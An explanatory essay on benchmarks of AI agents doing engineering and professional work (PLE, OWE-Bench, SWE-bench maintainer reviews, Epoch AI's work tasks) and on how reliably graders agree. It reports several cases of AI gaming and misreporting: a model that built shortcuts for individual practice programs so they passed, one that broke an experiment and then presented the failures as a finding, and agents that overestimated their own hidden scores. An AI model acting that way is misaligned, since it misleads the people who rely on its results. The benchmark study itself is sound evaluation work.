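Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) tests this kind of work. Google released it in October 2026 with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check AI tests. Despite the name, it has no exam questions. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. Each task comes with 61 files on average, including superseded drawings and irrelevant sheets. The agent has up to six hours and no internet access, and it must deliver the files an engineer would hand over.

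About half of the tasks also have hard checks, which are requirements that a design must pass before it can earn points. In most PLE tasks, however, a design that fails a hard check loses only the points for low cost or good performance.

### From a project folder to a grade

One task is written like a message from a busy manager, who won't release a cost estimate until someone has checked Section 2 against the plans. A colleague wants to send the estimate to a surety broker, who arranges a guarantee that the work will be finished. The agent has to write a memo with the corrected subtotal, a table of every changed quantity or price, and a new rounded figure for the guarantee.

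The estimate is a spreadsheet somewhere in the project folder. The agent has to compare it with three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet plan set and with a report on water levels in the pipes. It then has to apply the stated pricing rules and save the memo as a Word file.

Claude Opus 5.5 grades the memo against a rubric. The criterion that the corrected subtotal is $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while presentation criteria have a weight of 1. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

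Like an exam, this task has an answer key accurate to the cent, but the agent has to find the relevant numbers itself. The task also has no hard check. Suppose the rubric has 3 criteria weighted 10 and 18 weighted 1. A memo that got only the subtotal and the guarantee wrong, each weighted 10, would score 28/48, or 58%, although nobody should send it to the broker.

Other tasks have many acceptable solutions. In one, the agent receives a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets, along with floor plans, equipment schedules and design codes. It has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers through the empty ceiling space. Every row of cabinets and every cooling unit needs a connection, nothing may collide, and the routes should be short. A program inspects the finished model and measures the routes. If a pipe runs through a cable tray, or one row has no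 supply, the whole design scores zero.

### Two ways to make a task

Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks themselves, including the project files and the rubrics. For the other 41, engineers filled in a form with the situation, the goal, the constraints and the files to deliver. An AI agent called the Creator then collected real documents, built the project folder, and wrote a reference design and a grading program.

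A second agent, the Solver, attempted each of these tasks, typically three times, without access to the grader. If its average score was above a set limit, the Creator studied the Solver's approach and made the task harder. After an independent audit of the reference answers, Mercor's engineers validated each task and made it even harder where they could.

| | Written by engineers | Built with AI agents |
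|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 44 | 41 |
| Separate projects | 12 | 41 |
| Average number of project files | 63 | 59 |
| Average size of those files | 3.0 MB | 38.1 MB |
| Average number of files to deliver | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Average pay to engineers per task | $4,663 | $3,157 |

The engineers' own tasks include jobs an outsider might not think of, such as answering a plan reviewer's comments or writing a close-out letter. But the engineers invented the projects because they could not use clients' confidential files. The 44 tasks also share 12 projects, so a mistake in one project could affect several tasks. And a list of yes-or-no criteria can't distinguish an adequate design from a good one. Han and colleagues describe two wiring schedules that both meet the code, although one costs over 20% more to install.

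The Creator worked mostly from real material, such as government criteria, published standards and manufacturers' data. Its tasks include more 3D models and account for all ten structural tasks. Engineers' pay per task was about a third lower, but this excludes the cost of running the agents. Gao and colleagues gave AI a smaller role in building EngiWorld. Experts defined each task and what counted as acceptable, while AI helped prepare the files and write the verifiers.

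Claude Opus 5 served as both the Creator, which built the task, and the Solver, so both agents might misread a building code in the same way. The Solver would then pass, and only the audit or an engineer could reveal the error.

Making tasks harder until a model fails also creates a risk that the model fails because a task is faulty. Suppose 5 of 100 draft tasks have a grader that rejects good designs. The Solver fails those 5 and also 20 of the 95 sound tasks. If the makers kept only the tasks it failed, the share of faulty ones would rise from 5% to 20%. The Creator could keep more of the sound tasks by revising easy ones instead of discarding them. But each revision could introduce a fault, and a serious fault would make the Solver fail and so end the process.

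Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers rejected questions that models could answer, seems to have had a similar problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) asked physicists to review answers marked wrong on several benchmarks. Most of the reviewed cases were due to faults in the benchmark or its grading. After the physicists corrected reference answers and repaired or removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

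PLE has better protection against faulty tasks than a simple filter would provide, because the Creator's instructions ruled out vague requests and hidden grading traps, and engineers reviewed every task at the end. But Han and colleagues don't report how many faults the engineers found, so it is hard to judge how many remain.

Selection probably isn't the only reason for the low scores. The engineers' own tasks apparently didn't go through the Solver, yet the best configuration scored 53.1% on them, compared with 48.0% on the tasks built with agents. This comparison is loose because the two groups use different scoring rules.

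### What a failed hard check costs

Most of the tasks built with agents use this formula:

*s* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*GO*′

Here *p* is the share of all checks that the design passes. Hard checks concern safety and feasibility, and *G* is 1 if the design passes all of them and 0 otherwise. *O*′ measures how good the design is. Soft checks, such as those on documentation, affect only *p*.

When the goal is a cheap design, the grader first calculates *O* = *c*(bound)/*c*, where *c* is the design's cost and *c*(bound) is a cost that no compliant design can go below. It then compares *O* with the value for a compliant design that nobody has tried to optimise:

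*O*′ = (*O* − *O*(naive))/(1 − *O*(naive))

The grader limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a cabling job has 30 checks, a lower bound of $80,000 and an unoptimised design that costs $100,000, so *O*(naive) is 0.8. Four designs would score as follows:

| Design | Cost | Checks passed | All hard checks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | $100,000 | 30 | yes | 40% |
| A | $90,000 | 30 | yes | 67% |
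| B, with a soft check failed | $90,000 | 29 | yes | 65% |
| C, with one cable too thin | $82,000 | 29 | no | 39% |

Design C gets no points for its low price, so there is no incentive to save money on safety. It would have scored zero under EngiWorld's rule, but here it scores only one point less than the unoptimised design, which a firm could build. A score of about 40% can therefore belong to a safe but expensive design or to a cheap one that might overheat.

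Four tasks use stricter graders. Two are ceiling layouts like the one above, and two are site-design tasks, where an infeasible design scores at most 50%.

The formula also partly protects against designs that are right for the wrong reasons. The agent must list each requirement it applied, with its clause and value, and the grader checks this list against the source documents.

### How 91% becomes 41.3%

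On the tasks built with agents, the best configuration's deliverables met an average of 91% of their individual constraints. Only 41.3% of the deliverable items passed every hard check. (A task can ask for several items, and its score is their average.)

A simple illustration shows how both figures can be true. As with repeated attempts at one question, the chances multiply, so a design with a 91% chance of passing each of ten independent checks passes them all with probability

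0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With 30 such checks, the chance would be only 6%. The closeness of 39% to the actual 41.3% is a coincidence, because the number ten is invented, the 91% also includes soft checks, and real checks are not independent.

Some faults break several requirements at once. A cable that is too thin, for example, may exceed both its current and voltage-drop limits. When failures overlap like this, the share of designs that pass every check rises, up to 91% if the ten checks always passed or failed together.

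Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. *91% ≈ 0%？* (郑佳美, 2026), an article on PLE for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes an agent that moves a cable tray to avoid a collision. This makes the cable longer, so an earlier voltage calculation may no longer hold. Similarly, a narrower pipe in a cooling system saves material but may need a stronger pump. If each of the ten checks still had a 91% pass rate, but no design failed more than one, only 10% of designs would pass them all.

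If designs pass an average of 91% of ten safety checks, anywhere from 10% to 91% of the designs could pass all ten. Finding out how many are safe requires counting them, as Han and colleagues did.

The 41.3% is also more informative about safety than the overall score. Under the formula, a design that passes 91% of the checks earns about 36 points for doing so, even if it fails a hard check. Those points probably account for most of the 48.0% that the best configuration scored on these tasks.

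### The results, and no engineers to compare them with

Han and colleagues tested 14 models, 12 of them in each of seven harnesses and two in a single harness each. Every combination attempted every task three times. The table gives four of the models in their best harness:

| Model | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | $17.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3% | $9.15 |
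| Gemini 4 Argon | 43.2% | $8.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.2% | $2.55 |

These averages cover all 85 tasks. The researchers planned to publish 29 and keep 56 private for a competition. According to 郑佳美, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code scored 48.3% on the private set, coincidentally the same as GPT-6 Astra's score on the full set. If Claude's private-set score and full-set average come from the same runs, it must have averaged about 55% on the public tasks, which may be easier. People can now run PLE themselves, as Rogge (2026) did with six open models in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, so the private set will also give some protection against contamination.

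Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on only seven tasks and below 50% on 48, so its average of 50.6% doesn't mean that it completed half of the jobs. It did best in civil engineering, with 69.9%, and worst in mechanical engineering, with 40.5%. Scores also varied when the same configuration attempted the same task three times, with an average gap of 15.4 points between the best and worst attempts across the seven harnesses.

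Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is small for a test with 85 tasks, and Claude also judged the rubric tasks. When Gemini 4 Argon judged them instead, Gemini's score rose by 2.3 points more than Claude's. This would change the overall gap between Gemini and Claude by only about one point, but a similar effect could matter more in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

Llama 4 Maverick scored less than 1% in every harness, although it had done well on EngiBench's structured problems. It's an old model, and operating software for hours requires skills that those problems don't test, but its exam-type scores didn't indicate that it would fail almost completely.

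The results don't include Claude Fable 5.2, which has since nearly doubled its predecessor's score on BenchCAD, so their top score of about 50% may soon be beaten.

Engineers wrote and reviewed the tasks, but nobody reports how a practising engineer would score with the same folder, six hours and hard checks. Mercor does have a human baseline for accounting. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. Without that result, a model that scored 50% on them would have looked mediocre, even though it did better than the average junior accountant. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 of its attempts, most likely because the tasks were fairly short and well defined. These results don't show how engineers would do on PLE, though they suggest that engineers might not get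 100% either.

### When a reviewer can send the design back

A licensed engineer may review an engineer's first draft and return it with comments, and some of PLE's tasks consist of answering such comments. Fixing a cable that is too thin in one of 32 circuits may take a few minutes. But agents in PLE get no comments on their own work and no chance to revise it, so the 41.3% is a pass rate for unreviewed designs.

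This makes strict grading look unfair to a useful assistant, but the reviewer doesn't have the grader's list of failed checks and has to find the errors in several mostly correct files. Clash-detection software would quickly find a pipe that runs through a cable tray. But if the agent took a motor's power from a superseded schedule, the cable calculation could look perfect, and the reviewer would have to go back to the project folder to find the mistake.

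Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to produce a design alone, and 2 hours to correct a fault in the agent's version. Since 58.7% of the agent's designs need a correction, a 5-hour review brings the average total to 5 + 0.587 × 2, or about 6.2 hours. If a reliable review takes 18 hours because it means redoing most of the calculations, the total is 19.2 hours, and the agent saves less than an hour. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so the value of a design with one fault depends largely on how easily the reviewer can find the fault, which PLE doesn't measure.

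Giving zero also hides progress. A ceiling layout with one collision gets the same score as one with 50, although the first is much closer to being usable. On the four tasks with stricter graders, about 70% of runs scored zero because they failed one of these gates, so those scores can't distinguish many of the weaker models from each other.

The same choice comes up in software. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues for reporting scores for individual components as well as for the complete result, just as programmers test both the parts and the whole program. Reporting PLE's 91% and 41.3% side by side does this fairly well, but combining them in one formula loses the distinction between a safe design and a nearly safe one.

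A fairer test for a firm with reviewers would add a second round, in which the agent gets an engineer's comments and has to correct the design without breaking anything else. The models tested on EngDesign improved when they could revise their work, but they received the grader's measurements, which a human reviewer would first have to produce. The test should also record how long the reviewer took in the second round and which faults they missed, because a missed fault could end up in the building.

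## Solutions that pass the supplied tests and fail on new cases

Engineers usually test a design on whatever loads, data or sample inputs they have before anyone reviews it. Many benchmarks now give an agent cases to test on too, which makes the task more realistic. But passing those cases is not quite the same as doing the job. The agent can keep changing its design until every supplied case passes, and the result may work on few others. Benchmark makers can detect this with hidden cases, which the agent does not see while it works.

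### Three listed loads and the wind

A flat steel bar, fixed to the wall at one end, will hold a shop's sign 400 mm out over the pavement. The brief lists three loads, all pulling the free end down: 100 N from the sign, 250 N when ice covers it, and 800 N when a window cleaner grabs it. The stress must stay within 165 MPa, and a lighter bar scores higher.

For a bar of thickness *b*, height *h* and length *L*, a downward force *F* produces a stress of 6*FL*/(*bh*²). Because the height is squared, the cheapest way to pass is to make the bar tall and thin:

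| | Bar A, 4 × 54 mm | Bar B, 12 × 32 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign alone, 100 N down | 21 MPa | 20 MPa |
| Sign with ice, 250 N down | 51 MPa | 49 MPa |
| Window cleaner, 800 N down | 165 MPa | 156 MPa |
| Wind, 150 N sideways | 417 MPa | 78 MPa |
| Mass | 0.68 kg | 1.21 kg |

The brief doesn't list wind as a load, but a gale could push on a sign of this size with 150 N. For a sideways force, *b* and *h* swap places in the formula, and bar A is far too weak because it is thin. Ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 MPa, and the stress in bar A would exceed that, so the bar would fold. Bar A still passes under the three listed loads, and it is lighter than bar B by almost half. Repeating those three tests more carefully would not reveal this weakness.

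### How OWE-Bench keeps its final cases apart

Mercor, which helped to make PLE, released a benchmark in November 2026 that measures this kind of failure. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 26 tasks: eight in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. The agent gets a starting solution, documentation, some data or examples, and 4 to 18 hours. It can search a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026. When it submits, the system freezes its files, and a separate verifier runs them on the hidden cases. All scores come from running programs, comparing shapes or simulation, and no language model grades the work.

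Experts with a postgraduate degree or at least ten years' experience wrote the tasks. In some tasks, the hidden cases come from the same source as the supplied ones, such as further chess puzzles of the same kind. In others, the supplied cases include their answers, as when a drawing comes with the finished part. Some hidden cases deliberately differ from the supplied ones, for example by using data from machines the agent has never seen.

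The makers checked that the grading was fair by confirming that an empty submission got the lowest score and the unchanged starting solution got the expected score. They also told agents to cheat, giving them the verifier's source code in some trials, and looked at what worked. Three people had to approve each task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but the makers kept only 26. They also rejected any task on which a leading agent already did well, so the low scores partly result from selection, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam.

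As in EngiWorld's optimisation tasks, the score measures improvement from the starting solution (0%) towards a ceiling set for each task (100%). Some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle, while others are estimates of what current technology could achieve. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model is half as good as an engineer, and the results don't include engineers' scores.

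Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 41.2%. Fable's lead over Astra is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few tasks it could be from 4 to 17 points. Astra, Opus and Sol are too close to rank against each other.

### An aircraft with twelve practice flights

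In one task, an agent designs a small electric aircraft as a CAD model with adjustable dimensions and chooses its operating settings. The agent gets a brief, a working but mediocre design, a catalogue of parts and the autopilot's code. It has limited access to the grading simulator, twelve practice flights and a limited budget for measuring parts on a test bench, so it has to write its own physics models to decide which changes are worth a flight. After submission, the simulator flies the aircraft 34 times on three missions, varying the wind, the build and the behaviour of the mechanisms.

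The starting design's result is 0.227 and the ceiling is 1, so a result of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227), or 48%. Of the 112 attempts, only one, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling.

The researchers also scored each finished aircraft on the practice conditions, which the agents couldn't do themselves. Averaged over all the models, the designs scored about 42% on the practice conditions and 29% on the hidden flights. The practice score was still a very good way to choose between designs. Choosing the best of each model's eight attempts by practice score raised the average hidden score from 29% to 50%, while choosing by the hidden score itself would have raised it to 54%.

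### The deployment gap

Cole and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the deployment gap. They could measure it on 21 tasks, where it averaged 18 points. These are some of the results, averaged over all fourteen models:

| Task | Hidden cases | Supplied score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to solve chess puzzles | Same source | 26% | 26% | 0 |
| Designing concrete buildings | Same source | 28% | 25% | 3 |
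| Designing an aircraft | Different on purpose | 42% | 29% | 13 |
| Turning drawings into CAD parts | Supplied cases had answers | 41% | 22% | 19 |
| Shortening a database's change log | Same source | 74% | 19% | 54 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | Different on purpose | 94% | 24% | 70 |

The average therefore covers tasks with almost no gap and a few with a very large one. The satellite task and one on diagnosing faulty bearings in unfamiliar machines account for more than a third of the total gap. Without these two, the average falls to 12 points.

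In the CAD task, Gemini 4 Argon's best program rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored far lower on hidden ones. On a similar flange, it made the outline too big and scored 0.14 out of 1. On a bracket, it replaced a leaning upright with a short, straight block and scored zero. In software, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the supplied cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. For instance, when GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up a version of Python, it built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the part that runs all programs.

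A gap can also arise because the hidden cases are harder, in which case even an excellent solution would lose points. To check for this, we can compare the agents' losses with those of the best-known concrete designs. Agents lost more points between the supplied buildings and the hidden ones than those designs did, but about half of the extra loss was associated with building size, which matters more in the hidden set.

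The models ranked almost the same on the supplied and hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the supplied cases and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if they had counted. A buyer can therefore usually compare models by their supplied scores, but an engineer who relies on those scores to decide whether to trust a particular solution could be badly misled.

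The agents' own forecasts gave little warning of this problem. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the run's hidden score. These forecasts predicted a drop of only about 5.5 points on new cases and were 21 points too high on average. In half of the runs, the model had mentioned a risk that the solution wouldn't carry over, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

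In one experiment, agents got an extra hour to improve finished work, and some were told to test every change on the supplied cases and keep the original if nothing beat it. Those agents resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, against 3% for agents without the instructions, but their average score on hidden cases was no better. When a solution did worse on the hidden cases after the extra hour, its score on the supplied cases had usually stayed the same or risen.

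### More hours, and the promise of more hours

Every model that the researchers tested at different time limits did better with more time. The limits ran from 1/128 of each task's normal allowance up to the full amount:

| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
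| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a firm that wants a quick answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice for one that can wait overnight. A leaderboard with a single time limit would show only one of these rankings.

On the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. It used up its twelve practice flights in a median of 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and stopped soon afterwards, but spread them over 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit. A limit of sixteen hours added another 11 points. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, worked for about an hour and a half whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen, and scored the same.

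Splitting the time between two attempts usually gave a worse result than spending it all on one. In a randomised comparison on five tasks, one full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the better of two half-length runs, chosen using the supplied cases. The full-length run would still have scored higher if the better half-length run had always been chosen.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

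The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into its main version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 real problems from such projects. Epoch AI explains that the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch, one for the fix and one to check that everything else still works.

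The supplied tests can miss faults because they cover only some cases. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), cited by Cole and colleagues, found patches that passed the tests the agent could see but failed on other cases. A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes every test.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

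People disagree about code, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, much of it reflecting how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

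Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so for these the test score was wrong as a measure of working software. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models tended to fail for this milder reason. A maintainer's comments might have been enough to fix many of those patches, but the agents got none, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

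METR's procedure is in effect a benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a change. It shows that such a benchmark needs reviewers who know the project, patches with no names attached, and accepted human work for comparison. It also takes a lot of work, because the maintainers have to review new patches for every new model. They reviewed without the usual automatic checks, and METR told them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which favored the models. The results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show why a 60% test score doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's problems.

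### Work that Epoch AI's own staff would have to accept

Epoch AI held newer models to the standard it uses for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), its researchers gave models tasks from their own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by hand. The score is the share of rubric items that the output meets, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

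In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so a test that only checked for output would have passed it.

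The second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

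A similar mismatch had appeared in October, when GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was behind it, yet the two tied on the work tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Two comparisons can't prove that the index undervalues Claude models at this sort of work. The October round had only 11 tasks, and in a set that small, large differences on two or three tasks could produce most of a 17-point lead.

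No model passed any task, but that result also depends partly on which tasks remained. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for them. The tasks also don't involve designing a physical product, although planning an experiment has something in common with engineering.

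### Requirements that nobody wrote down

One objection to hidden cases is that they may test something nobody asked for. It is fair to test an outdoor sign against wind, which any engineer would expect, but not against being hit by a lorry, unless the brief mentions a narrow street or low clearance. Competent engineers would disagree about many other conditions, and a benchmark maker can lower every score by choosing harsher ones.

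OWE-Bench's results allow a rough test of the objection. The objection is weakest where the hidden cases come from the same source as the supplied ones, because the agent has already seen the kind of case it must handle. On the nine tasks where this is true, the gap still averaged 10.6 points. But two of them, the database log and the Python task, account for more than 80% of the combined gap, and on five tasks the gap was at most about three points. Agents can evidently fail badly even when the requirements haven't changed, though they didn't on most of these tasks.

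The bearing task is harder to judge. Its description asks for a method that works on unseen machines, but the agent had no data from those machines to test on. Every solution scored 100% on the supplied data. An engineer might also have lost many points on the new machines, but could be expected to warn the client that the perfect score proved very little. The models predicted drops of only 15 to 18 points on this task and the satellite one, but the actual drops were 67 and 70 points.

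Software tests sometimes reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change rather than every acceptable solution, so a patch could do what the description asks and still fail because it words an error message differently. Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed in some way. But when METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. Overly strict tests therefore explain little of the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' judgments, and the maintainers were in any case stricter than the tests.

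Like exam candidates, OWE-Bench's agents have no client to ask, so when an agent fails a hidden case involving wind, evaluators can't tell whether it never thought of the wind or would have asked about it.

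## Errors introduced by graders, rubrics and test setups

OWE-Bench needs no human or model graders because a program can run or measure every submission. But engineers also write reports, reviews and letters, such as a letter explaining to a couple why their ceiling needs a deeper beam. Someone has to read these and judge how good they are, and a second reader may disagree.

The most direct way to grade answers is to ask experts. For *GDPval* (2025), people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. This is too slow for a large benchmark. PLE's 86 combinations of model and harness made more than 11,000 attempts at the 44 tasks with rubrics. At one attempt an hour, an engineer working full time would need more than five years to grade them. Instead, a model can read each answer and decide which rubric criteria it meets,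 and a program then adds up the points.

For the open-ended problems in EngiBench, Zhou and colleagues had models mark the answers and people adjust the marks. They also tried each kind of grader alone. GPT-4.1 averaged 7.05 out of 10 when only models marked its answers and 7.21 when only people did. The models' ranking was less stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.1 Mini with either kind of grader alone, but scored lower in the main results, which used the combined method.

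### One answer under two rubrics

Suppose a model gives this advice for the kitchen:

*Use a steel beam 160 mm deep with a section modulus of 280 cm³. It is strong enough for the load, and its sag will be within normal limits. Ask the builder to check the foundations before work starts.*

A vague rubric might award up to ten points for "a safe and practical solution". One engineer gives the answer 8, because the strength is right and it mentions both sag and foundations. Another calculates the sag, gets 38 mm, and gives it 2. A more precise rubric leaves less room for this:

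| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Bending stress is at most 165 MPa | 3 | 3 (161 MPa) |
| Sag under full load is at most 25 mm | 4 | 0 (38 mm) |
| The answer includes a calculation of the sag | 1 | 0 |
| The answer asks for a check of the foundations | 2 | 2 |

Both engineers would now give it 5. They might still object that an unusable beam shouldn't earn half marks, but that is a disagreement about the rubric, which they can settle once and apply to every answer.

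A rubric can also be too precise. Requiring a section modulus of at least 420 cm³ would make grading trivial, but like an answer key, it would fail an engineer who proposed a valid alternative, such as supporting the beam with a post in the middle.

Detailed rubrics still leave room for judgement. In one of Zhou and colleagues' scored examples, about a team that holds up a drum with ropes, an answer suggested a damping term but never added it to the model. The grader noted this but still gave three of the four points for optimisation strategy, when another grader could reasonably have given one.

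Yes-or-no criteria avoid such arguments about partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI-written research reports, found that model judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more when there were two possible marks instead of three. Some of that gain is automatic, since fewer marks leave fewer ways to disagree. More detailed criteria don't always help. In *DEER* (2025), another test of research reports, five model judges agreed with each other less when they followed detailed criteria than when they gave an overall impression. Their marks matched human marks best when they were also given experts' notes on what to look for in each task.

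### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of criteria on which two graders reach the same verdict, but chance alone can make it high. Suppose two engineers check the same 100 criteria:

| | Second engineer: met | Second engineer: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: met | 70 | 10 |
| First engineer: not met | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 criteria. But each of them marked 80 as met, so if they had ticked boxes at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's κ measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

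κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375

κ has the same formula as Scott's π, except that the chance agreement *P*ₑ is calculated from each grader's own rate of each verdict. If both engineers had marked half the criteria as met, the same 80% agreement would give a κ of 0.6. A grader who marked everything as met would also agree with the first engineer 80% of the time, but κ would be 0.

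In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges. They warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, corresponds to a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. The correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 85% also excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them, and ties are hard to agree on.

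### How well graders agree on professional work

There is little evidence on how well model judges agree with people when grading engineering work. In *TO-Agents* (2026), people and a model judge rated structural designs, such as cantilevers, from 1 to 5. *Enginuity* (2026) tests how well models understand engineering diagrams, and one expert rescored 15 model outputs to check the model judges.

Software has better data. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, present 60 tasks that senior software engineers wrote with deliberately incomplete requests, such as "Make this faster". A model grades each attempt against a hidden rubric. The table compares these results with those from law and finance in *PRBench* (2025), from a range of professional tasks in *MKA* (2026), and from GDPval:

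| Work graded | Measure | Experts with each other | Model judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural designs, first set | κ | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Structural designs, second set | κ | – | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Engineering diagrams | κ | – | 0.40 |
| Law and finance | κ | 0.59 | about 0.60 for the best judges |
| Software | raw agreement | about 85% | 85% to 86% |
| GDPval's 44 occupations | raw agreement | 71% | 66% |
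| MKA's professional tasks | raw agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Much of the variation probably comes from what the graders had to decide. The structural ratings were partly a matter of taste, and 89% of the model judge's ratings were between 2 and 4, while people used the whole scale. MKA's criteria evidently left little to interpret, since three people all agreed on 99.7% of them.

GDPval's automatic grader agrees with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agree with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference because some agreement happens by chance. If graders would agree half the time by chance, the κ values are 0.32 for the automatic grader and 0.42 for human graders.

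The 85% agreement on software applies to single criteria, but an attempt in sudo L7 passes only if it meets every criterion of the two highest severities. A task has about six of these on average. If a second grader had an independent 85% chance of confirming each verdict, it would confirm all six passes only 0.85⁶ ≈ 38% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster on the same debatable criteria. The comparison with engineers covered three other models but not GPT-6 Sol, which grades the leaderboard. Heiner and colleagues chose GPT-6 Sol after an internal comparison rated it on a par with leading graders and much cheaper.

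A model judge can agree reasonably well with people and still be too generous. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that, on business cases, two human marks were within ten points of each other 47% of the time, and a human mark and a model mark 40% of the time. But the model's marks were 6.4 points higher on average. If the judge is equally generous to every system, this has little effect on their ranking, but it can greatly affect which ones reach a pass mark.

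The result also depends on which experts count as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

High agreement between model judges is weaker evidence of correct grading than agreement with people. When Han and colleagues regraded Claude Opus 5.5's work on PLE, a second pass by the same judge repeated 98.7% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon agreed with that pass on about 96% of verdicts (κ = 0.90). But Han and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, so the judges could all be making the same errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that model judges agreed more with each other, but no more with people, after rubrics were clarified without using human marks.

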